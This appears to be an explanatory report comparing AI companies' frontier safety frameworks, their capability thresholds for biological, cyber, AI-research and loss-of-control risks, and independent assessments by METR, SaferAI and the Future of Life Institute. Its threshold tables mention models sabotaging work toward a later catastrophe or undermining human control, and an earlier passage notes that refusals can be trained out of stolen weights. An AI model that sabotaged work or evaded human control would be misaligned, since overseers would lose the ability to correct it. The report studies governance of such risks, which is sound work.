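# Do AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks converge on shared standards?

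## What safety frameworks are and what convergence would mean

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable models. The company names the dangerous abilities it will test for and commits to some response if a model has them. The best-known examples come from the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies with such a policy by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year.

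These documents cover only extreme harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's first policy used almost the same threshold. Companies mostly address bias, misinformation and other everyday chatbot faults in other policies.

Each company writes its own framework, and someone blocked by one company's safeguards can try another company's model. No company can solve this problem alone, so how well the frameworks protect the public depends partly on how similar they are and on whether the companies act alike once their models become dangerous.

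### From threat to release: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 went through every step a framework describes. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

The threat in this case was an amateur with a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had explained the reasoning two years earlier in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It said that a person with enough expertise in biology could probably build such a weapon already. The worry is that a language model spreads that expertise to many more people by walking them through laboratory protocols.

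A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Libraries and search engines also assist people, so the threshold needs a point of comparison. The policy's fuller text, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces, compares an attacker who has the model with one who has only the online resources of 2023. Both have funding and up to a year. The extra help that comes from the model is called uplift.

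Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports uplift trials on acquiring a bioweapon, attempts by experts to draw dangerous help out of the model, long virology tasks, and tests of whether the model could get around the screening of DNA orders. Such tests depend on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out everything a model can do. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them, and a thief who stole the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could train the refusals away. Anthropic (2023) thought this would almost certainly cost less than 1% of the original training cost.

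Opus 4 clearly beat an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the weapons-related tasks, and Anthropic decided that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. At the launch, Anthropic called this erring on the side of caution and kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

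Anthropic calls these safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Separate programs called classifiers check what users type and what the model answers, and block content that could help with weapons. Tighter security makes the model's weights harder to steal.

Finally, someone has to sign off on a model's release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

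Under these frameworks, companies approve a model for a particular type of release: internal use only, access for vetted users, public access over the internet, or weights that anyone can download. The same model can be acceptable for one type of release but not another, since a filter on the company's servers doesn't affect a downloaded copy. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that a model at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) might never pass its safety tests if the company released the weights.

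### Where the idea came from

Anthropic published the first framework, but in its announcement it credited ARC Evals, the organisation now called METR, with originating the idea. METR did not post its general proposal until a week after Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023.

Under METR's proposed template, a developer would state which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe, which protections it needs, how it will test, what it will do if the protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check on it. If a company could not prevent users from getting help with bioweapons, it would have to withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. If it could not secure the weights, it would have to stop developing further models with such abilities until it could. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people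 who thought it too early to worry, since companies would halt only where dangerous abilities appeared. That argument works only if the tests are accurate, and METR admitted that the science behind them was very new. Anthropic's later experience supports this caveat. After more than two years with its policy, the company reported that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026).

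Anthropic's version borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The company would test a model each time the model's effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It set the tests to trigger early, with a planned sixfold margin before the danger point. Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to scale outpaced its safety measures.

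OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy) from low to critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind's framework came on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, with early-warning tests for each and a mitigation plan that weighs benefits as well as risks.

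Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* dates the launch to a week before an AI summit in Seoul. At the summit, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish their own frameworks. By March 2025, METR had listed twelve published frameworks. The newcomers included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, as well as smaller developers such as Cohere, Magic, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

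Some convergence was part of the plan from the beginning. METR expected several developers to adopt policies, outsiders to compare and criticise them, and regulation to draw on the practices that survived. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top" and now counts this as a partial success, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI did, but Google DeepMind took eight months. "Broadly similar" also leaves out a difference that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic's safety levels took a broad view of a model, while the other two companies graded each ability separately. He saw a real difference of philosophy behind this.

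Four organisations outside the companies matter throughout this history. METR still evaluates models, and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* indexes the published frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has issued its own list of what a framework should contain. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and helps run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. Both governments created their institutes to test and study models but gave them no power to block a release.

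### What "voluntary" means

Anthropic still describes its policy as "our voluntary framework". "Voluntary" here means that the company is free to have no framework at all, and also that it writes the rules, judges whether it has kept them, and can change them.

A recent case at OpenAI illustrates the second of these powers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the 2025 text of its framework, once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI tightened its security controls, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, and monitored the rest. OpenAI interpreted the rule itself, and its reading may be fair, since "cannot rule out" is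 not the same as "has reached" and it did specify new controls.

Anthropic's change log lists nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. The company has chosen to place several constraints on itself. Its board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the board, and the company publishes what it has changed. Roughly once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether the outcomes were safe.

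METR predicted in its 2023 proposal that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks adequately, and that October it reworded the page after readers worried that it was offering frameworks as a substitute for regulation. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks of some kind. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations and left the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in documents separate from its own policy.

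### Convergence in form, in content and in practice

Frameworks converge when the differences between them shrink over time, so assessing convergence requires comparing them at more than one point in time. Convergence is not necessarily good, because every company could settle on a threshold that is much too high. METR noted in 2025 that there was no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level of risk.

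Frameworks converge in form when they come to have the same parts. This is the easiest kind of convergence to observe, because anyone can read the documents and check what they contain. A new framework with thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and a condition for stopping is evidence of convergence, while a document that responds to the same demand without those parts is evidence against it. IBM, for example, summarised its existing governance practices, and METR does not count that summary as a framework for severe risks.

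Two frameworks converge in content when their thresholds and safeguards are equivalent. One way to check is to apply both, on paper, to the same model and test results. If the model crosses a threshold for the same capability in both frameworks, and both then require safeguards of similar strength, their content matches. If only one framework has a threshold for that capability, the content differs.

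OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are similar in form but differ in content. Both have thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and named decision-makers. OpenAI's has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's version 3.4 covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but has no row for cyberattacks. If each company had a model with Astra's hacking skills and no other dangerous ability, OpenAI would have to act under its framework, while Anthropic's model would cross no threshold. The companies would match in practice only if Anthropic chose to restrict its model anyway.

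Frameworks can also diverge in content while keeping the same form. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, one of its four original categories, because it no longer fitted the company's definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

Convergence in practice means that companies treat equally dangerous models alike, whatever their documents contain. The best evidence for it so far comes from biology. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because none of them could rule out that its model would help someone make a biological weapon. This looks like convergence in practice, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The companies themselves reported the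 measures, and filters with similar descriptions can differ greatly in how easily an attacker gets past them. The three companies may also have acted alike only because their models reached similar abilities at about the same time, so their behaviour could diverge again once one company's models become more capable than the others'.

It would be evidence against convergence if one company tightly restricted a model while another released an equally capable one to the public without comparable protection. But it is hard to establish that two models are equally dangerous as long as each company relies mainly on its own tests of its own models.

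## What systematic comparisons of the frameworks have found

Several groups have systematically compared the frameworks, and they broadly agree that the leading companies' documents have the same parts but that the commitments in those parts differ a lot. There is little sign that the differences are shrinking.

### The same parts

For the December 2025 update of *Common Elements*, METR looked for nine elements in twelve companies' published policies and quoted the relevant passages. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, some kind of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and nine state when or how often they run evaluations. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability when they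 test it.

The same results look more uneven when sorted by company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements, and Amazon lacks only a condition for halting development. Cohere has four, and Naver and Nvidia have five each. None of these three sets capability thresholds, a serious omission.

METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, all of which had capability thresholds. Three quarters of the policies now have them. More companies have adopted frameworks, but some of the later adopters kept less of the original design.

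METR's count is easy to check because METR quotes the relevant passages. But vague commitments count as much as firm ones, so the count can show convergence only in form. For example, METR counts both OpenAI and Nvidia as having conditions for halting development. OpenAI's condition takes effect at its Critical level, while the passage quoted from Nvidia mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without specifying when that would be. The passage quoted from Google DeepMind gives examples of when the company would consider a risk acceptable, and readers have to infer that it would otherwise stop development.

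Two equally firm promises could take effect at very different levels of danger. METR warns that some of the policies differ substantially. Cohere's, for instance, covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, while most of the others focus on catastrophes.

### How much the companies promise

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, assessed the same companies' frameworks more critically in work it revised in March 2026. It scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, drawn from an approach that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider". Two researchers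 did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

One of SaferAI's criteria is how often a company repeats its evaluations. For full marks, a company has to repeat them both at regular intervals and after a set amount of scaling, and justify the frequency. Anthropic's policy at the time called for a comprehensive assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. SaferAI gave it 100%. Naver got 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and Microsoft got 75% for testing at least every six months.

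SaferAI gave OpenAI 0% because it has no regular testing schedule, while METR gives it credit for stating when it will test. OpenAI evaluates every frontier model it plans to release externally, any agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do, and existing models when the conditions of their deployment change significantly. Meta and Amazon also meet METR's criterion and score zero on SaferAI's. The zero seems harsh for OpenAI, since a test before each major release could catch more than a test every six months, though a schedule would also catch a model that becomes more dangerous after release because people find better ways to use it.

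This criterion carries 25% of the weight in a group about monitoring capabilities. That group makes up 40% of the monitoring half of risk treatment, and risk treatment is a quarter of the total:

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125

Full marks on this criterion therefore add 1.25 percentage points to a company's overall score. OpenAI finished only about one point behind Anthropic, so a different judgment on this criterion alone could have changed which company came first.

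Overall scores were low. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 at 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational, and a young industry was bound to compare poorly with nuclear power, so the differences between companies matter more here than the absolute scores.

SaferAI considers risk analysis and evaluation the weakest dimension. Ten of the twelve companies scored below 22% on it, and OpenAI scored highest, at 28%. However, its median of 17% is one point above the median for risk identification. Risk treatment has the highest median, 21%, and Anthropic's 49% for governance is the highest score in any dimension.

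SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. This figure is more useful than the ranking for judging convergence, because if all the frameworks had the same content, a company would gain nothing by borrowing from the others. Even Anthropic could gain 20 points by borrowing.

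The companies' frameworks are quite different, particularly in governance. OpenAI scored 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk but 0% for an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 10% for an advisory committee and 75% for its risk officer. G42 scored 90% for a management-level risk committee, on which nine of the other companies scored 0%.

The 54% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of what companies could achieve. Taking the highest of twelve scores tends to favor those where the scorers were generous. Also, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI places at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). As SaferAI acknowledges, a company whose models are nowhere near dangerous can promise a great deal while giving up little.

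Adopting the best available provisions would raise the median score from 20% to 75% in governance, but only from 17% to 39% in risk analysis. SaferAI suggests this is because companies can take governance practices from banks and airlines, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If so, companies could converge on governance by copying, but converging on sound thresholds would take new research.

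The frameworks are most alike in what they leave out. All twelve companies scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. None scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk beyond those it had already listed, or for setting a measurable standard that its misuse safeguards must meet, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

### The missing link between thresholds and risk

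*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why risk analysis scored so badly. It compares the frameworks with international risk management standards, which other high-stakes industries have used for decades. The comparison is qualitative and aims to inform future standards, so it does not rank the frameworks.

Systematic comparisons have found that the frameworks include several things that general standards lack. Companies name particular risks from advanced AI in advance, set capability thresholds for them and specify what triggers an evaluation. Some also have channels for reporting incidents or bring in outside assessors. The general standards were not written for frontier AI, so they are often too abstract to settle such matters, and the bodies that maintain them update them too slowly to keep up with the technology.

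The standards provide a way to connect a test result to a level of risk. An organisation that follows them has to justify its criteria for acceptable risk, make clear what its assessments imply about that risk, and check whether its methods work. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often leave these steps implicit. Many don't define risk, explain their choice of thresholds, or relate evaluation results to the likelihood and severity of harm.

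SaferAI found that none of the twelve companies expresses the risk it will tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. For example, the policy that led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 did not state what probability of an attack would be acceptable once those safeguards were in place.

Two companies can both promise to reduce a risk to an "acceptable" level while one tolerates a hundred times more risk than the other, and nothing in their frameworks would show the difference. Convergence in content is therefore hard to assess, and anyone who wants to compare the thresholds has to estimate the expected harm independently.

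### Little sign of the gaps closing

All of this describes frameworks at one point in time. The evidence on how they have changed is much thinner.

Two companies revised their frameworks during SaferAI's assessment, and both scored lower after the revision. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed some of the detail from its thresholds and replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw its framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Edits like these do, in a way, make frameworks converge, since vague documents resemble one another more than specific ones do, but this kind of convergence does not benefit the public. Two companies are also a small sample, and SaferAI notes that a company can simplify its published text without changing what it does. SaferAI's 2024 ratings cannot be added to this comparison because they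 scored system cards and research papers as well as frameworks.

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

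Safety frameworks are one of the six graded domains. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies have no framework. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, one step below xAI, because reviewers gave some credit for signing general commitments and having dedicated safety teams. The grades therefore reflect more than the quality of the frameworks.

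Eight of the companies also received overall grades in the December 2025 edition. Since then, four companies' grades have fallen (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek), three have not changed and only Meta's has risen. The grades ranged from C+ to D- in December and from C+ to F by the summer, even excluding Mistral, which was new, so on the face of it the companies are moving apart.

That reading needs some caution because the Future of Life Institute added one reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, between the editions, and the overall grade covers a lot that is unrelated to frameworks. The reviewers' comments on the frameworks are more informative. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), they criticized xAI for not specifying how crossing a threshold would lead to safeguards. Seven months later they repeated the criticism and called xAI's thresholds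 "effectively non-binding".

The comparisons did find one clear common trend, toward weaker commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The table puts the results side by side. A dash means that the company was outside the index.

| Company | Elements found by METR (of 9) | SaferAI score | Future of Life Institute grade for frameworks |
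|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | – |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | – |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | – |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | – |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | – |

The six companies with a full set of elements score between 18% and 34% on SaferAI's scale. By SaferAI's estimate, frameworks that contain the same elements still differ in content.

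Some comparisons disagree because they use different definitions. METR finds no condition for halting development in xAI's framework, while SaferAI gives xAI 50% for its policy on pausing, the joint highest score. SaferAI's criterion covers pausing either development or deployment, and xAI writes that it may temporarily shut down a system.

The rankings also depend on how the dimensions are weighted. SaferAI counts governance as a quarter of the total. Without it, the average of the other three dimensions puts OpenAI first with 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42 drops from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. How much weight governance deserves depends on what frameworks are for. Someone who mainly wants to know what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous might give it less than a quarter, while someone who doubts that companies will follow their own rules might give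 it more.

Rankings also depend on who does the scoring. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta sets out explicit threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind relies heavily on wording that leaves it discretion. The Future of Life Institute's index reverses the order, even though it borrowed SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence. The index's reviewers liked that Google DeepMind matches capability levels to published security levels, and thought Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks was inadequate. Both judgments are reasonable, and different scorers could easily reverse a one-point lead.

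Because of that borrowing, these comparisons do not independently confirm one another. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, led the work its criteria come from and co-authored the paper by Ziosi and colleagues. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third. METR's count has a separate origin, but METR came up with the idea of such frameworks, so its list of elements naturally resembles its own design. These connections don't make the findings wrong, but anything SaferAI's criteria overlook could be missed in the other assessments too.

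The comparisons also go out of date quickly. METR and SaferAI both assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, beginning with the one from February 2026 that removed the company's promise to pause unilaterally. SaferAI has since updated its public ratings, most recently in July 2026. The summer index accounts for the February change. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the best grade for its framework, so a high grade can reflect a detailed document as much as a firm commitment.

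METR, SaferAI, and Ziosi and colleagues all assess what companies have written, not what they do. SaferAI points out that this can overrate a company that promises a lot and does little. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying safety documentation. The method can also underrate a company that does more than it publishes.

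The index has a separate domain for companies' risk assessments of their current flagship models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ there, although their frameworks received three different grades. This could mean that the three companies' practices are more alike than their frameworks. But letter grades are coarse, and the Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies report their own testing accurately.

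## Where companies set their capability thresholds

Most safety frameworks have capability thresholds, but a given model would cross some companies' thresholds before others. The companies disagree about how much danger calls for action, and the disagreement is hard to see because they also measure different things.

### What the thresholds measure

Some thresholds describe what a model can do. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can automate a whole attack on "reasonably hardened targets". Testers can check this on a practice network without knowing anything about the model's users.

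Other thresholds describe the help a model gives a person. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make biological weapons is one example, so a company can use both approaches in the same document.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) goes a step further and uses expected harm. A model reaches the company's threshold for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is roughly the number of attacks, times the chance that each one succeeds, times the damage if it does. To apply such a threshold, a company has to look beyond the model and estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how well defenders would cope.

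Meta also considers release conditions, rating a model Moderate, High or Critical for a particular planned release, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains why most companies prefer capability thresholds in biology. These thresholds track risk less directly than limits on harm, but developers can measure them more easily. The choice affects convergence because two companies could agree exactly on which attacks would be intolerable and still rate the same model differently, if one considers only test results and the other also considers what would happen in the real world.

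The table compares the thresholds of the three companies that define them in the most detail. OpenAI's wording is the oldest. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version in August 2026. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still has the same three categories and the same two labels, High and Critical.

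| Domain | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower threshold | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds "expected harm at severe scale" |
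| Biological and chemical weapons, upper threshold | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require | Critical: can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can make a threat with no human involved | None |
| Cyberattacks, lower threshold | None | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add severe expected harm |
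| Cyberattacks, upper threshold | None | Critical: "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", or novel attacks from a high-level goal | None |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers, or "double the rate of progress" | High: like "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for everyone. Critical: full automation, or a fivefold speedup | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates"; separately, full automation of research teams' work |
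| Loss of control | Could carry out sabotage that raises the odds of "a later global catastrophe" | No threshold; under research | Tracked level: "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" |
| Manipulation | None | None | Exploratory: can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" |

The "tracked level" in the last column is new. Flynn and colleagues updated their announcement on 17 April 2026 to say that Google DeepMind was adding Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its main thresholds and help it notice less extreme risks sooner. The framework has one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the harm would be "significant but not severe", and one for models that might escape human control. It has none for cyberattacks or manipulation. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new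 levels an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The case for convergence is strongest in biology. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared the thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found slight variations on the idea that a model becomes dangerous when it significantly helps people with little scientific training to get, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. The Forum called this "non-expert uplift" and described an emerging consensus around it. The Forum is the companies' own association and has an interest in finding agreement, but it printed each company's wording, so readers can check the comparison.

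The wording partly supports the Forum. Amazon's threshold concerns people who are not subject-matter experts, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern people with a basic technical background. But the companies label people and levels of danger differently. OpenAI calls a person with basic technical training a novice, while Microsoft considers someone with a scientific or technical education medium-skilled. Both companies rate a model High if it helps this person with a known weapon. If the model could do the same for someone without such an education, Microsoft's 2025 framework would rate it Critical, but OpenAI would still rate it High because its Critical level requires a novel threat or a fully automated process.

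The companies also differ on whether a model must help with deploying a weapon as well as making one. OpenAI's threshold covers creating a weapon, while Amazon's requires that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" one. Anthropic's earlier wording was "obtaining, producing, or deploying", but its current threshold concerns people who create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it. A model that helped a science graduate grow a pathogen but not spread it would therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's. It would no longer cross Anthropic's either, if that threshold is read literally. Anthropic may not have intended this change, but its threshold is so short that readers have little besides the literal wording to interpret it by.

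Companies also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the online resources of 2023, but its current lower threshold has no stated baseline. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta compare a model with what is available at the time. For Microsoft that includes models with downloadable weights, and for Meta it includes other companies' most advanced models.

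Comparing each new model with those already on the market can hide a large total increase in risk, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a company would act if its model raised a novice's chance of success by ten percentage points, and each new model on the market adds four. No model crosses the threshold when compared with the one before it, but the third does when compared with what was available in 2021. The Forum also sees a drawback in fixed baselines, since a company that uses one may hold back while less careful developers carry on.

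All six thresholds depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", or on similar judgments of degree, and none includes a number. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this leaves each developer to decide how much help is too much.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it found it hard to judge whether the model had crossed the lower of its thresholds. In its current policy, Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. If a company can't tell when a model has crossed a threshold it wrote itself, similar wording at another company is weak evidence that the two would act at the same point.

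Google DeepMind has also moved away from the common wording since the Forum's comparison. The threshold the Forum quoted was about helping a "low-resourced actor" cause a mass casualty event. The current one also covers medium-resourced actors, and it refers to expected harm at "severe scale" instead of a mass casualty event. The company gives no figure for "severe" and does not describe the "reference scenarios" in which it measures uplift. The threshold does not mention expertise. A model that helped only trained virologists working alone with little money could therefore cross Google DeepMind's threshold without reaching OpenAI's High level, because such people are low-resourced but not novices.

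Still, these differences are small compared with those at the upper thresholds. The Forum found full consensus only that it is important to measure uplift to low-skilled people.

Anthropic revised its upper threshold in May 2026. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a novel weapon, from designing the agent to releasing it. The team would normally have to recruit such a specialist, and perhaps only a few hundred exist. The weapon must also have the potential for consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

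OpenAI's Critical level is in some respects easier to reach than Anthropic's upper threshold. The model only has to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, not to release it. A model also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. A model that could run a robotic laboratory and produce a well-known regulated pathogen would therefore reach OpenAI's Critical level but not Anthropic's upper threshold, which covers only novel weapons.

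Google DeepMind has no upper threshold for these weapons. Its second level, the new tracked one, is below the main threshold. As written, its framework therefore puts a model that can replace the world's best weapons scientists in the same class as one that only just gives dangerous help to amateurs.

Companies also differ on radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's threshold includes them. OpenAI lists them as a research topic but sets no threshold, and says it would consult the US government in responding to such a capability. Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered them, but the two weapons thresholds in its current policy name only chemical and biological weapons.

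### Cyberattacks

OpenAI distinguishes between familiar attacks and new ones. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit today's attackers, either by automating entire operations or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

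Google DeepMind has one level. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) judged that it describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's High, and that a common standard at that level would be feasible. They also pointed out that a model could reach OpenAI's High without reaching Google DeepMind's level, because OpenAI considers what the model can do, while Google DeepMind considers the harm that results.

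OpenAI would have to rate a model High if it could break into a typical company's network unaided, even if software makers were using similar models to repair flaws within hours, because OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't compare a model with what attackers could do without it. Google DeepMind could reasonably conclude that the same model adds little expected harm. Conversely, a model that automates nothing but gives modest help to a very large number of criminals might add severe expected harm without removing any particular bottleneck.

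OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies. This matters in practice now because GPT-6 Astra has reached that level, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Google DeepMind's thresholds don't distinguish a model like Astra from one that barely meets them, though the company could still respond more strongly to the more capable model.

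Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its May 2025 policy described the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks as a possible serious risk, but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. As Anterola and colleagues observe, Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026 without settling either. It still tests its models for this ability but is not obliged to act on any result.

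Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered the safeguards that the company's framework requires at the High level. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same test of hacking skills, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold for it to trigger. Anthropic still restricted the model, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software.

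The case is evidence against convergence in the frameworks' content, since the more capable model was subject to the weaker written requirement. It gives more support to convergence in practice, because both companies took precautions. But Anthropic's policy did not require the precaution it took, so the case is poor evidence of what Anthropic would do with a similar model under stronger commercial pressure, or of what another company without a cyber threshold would do.

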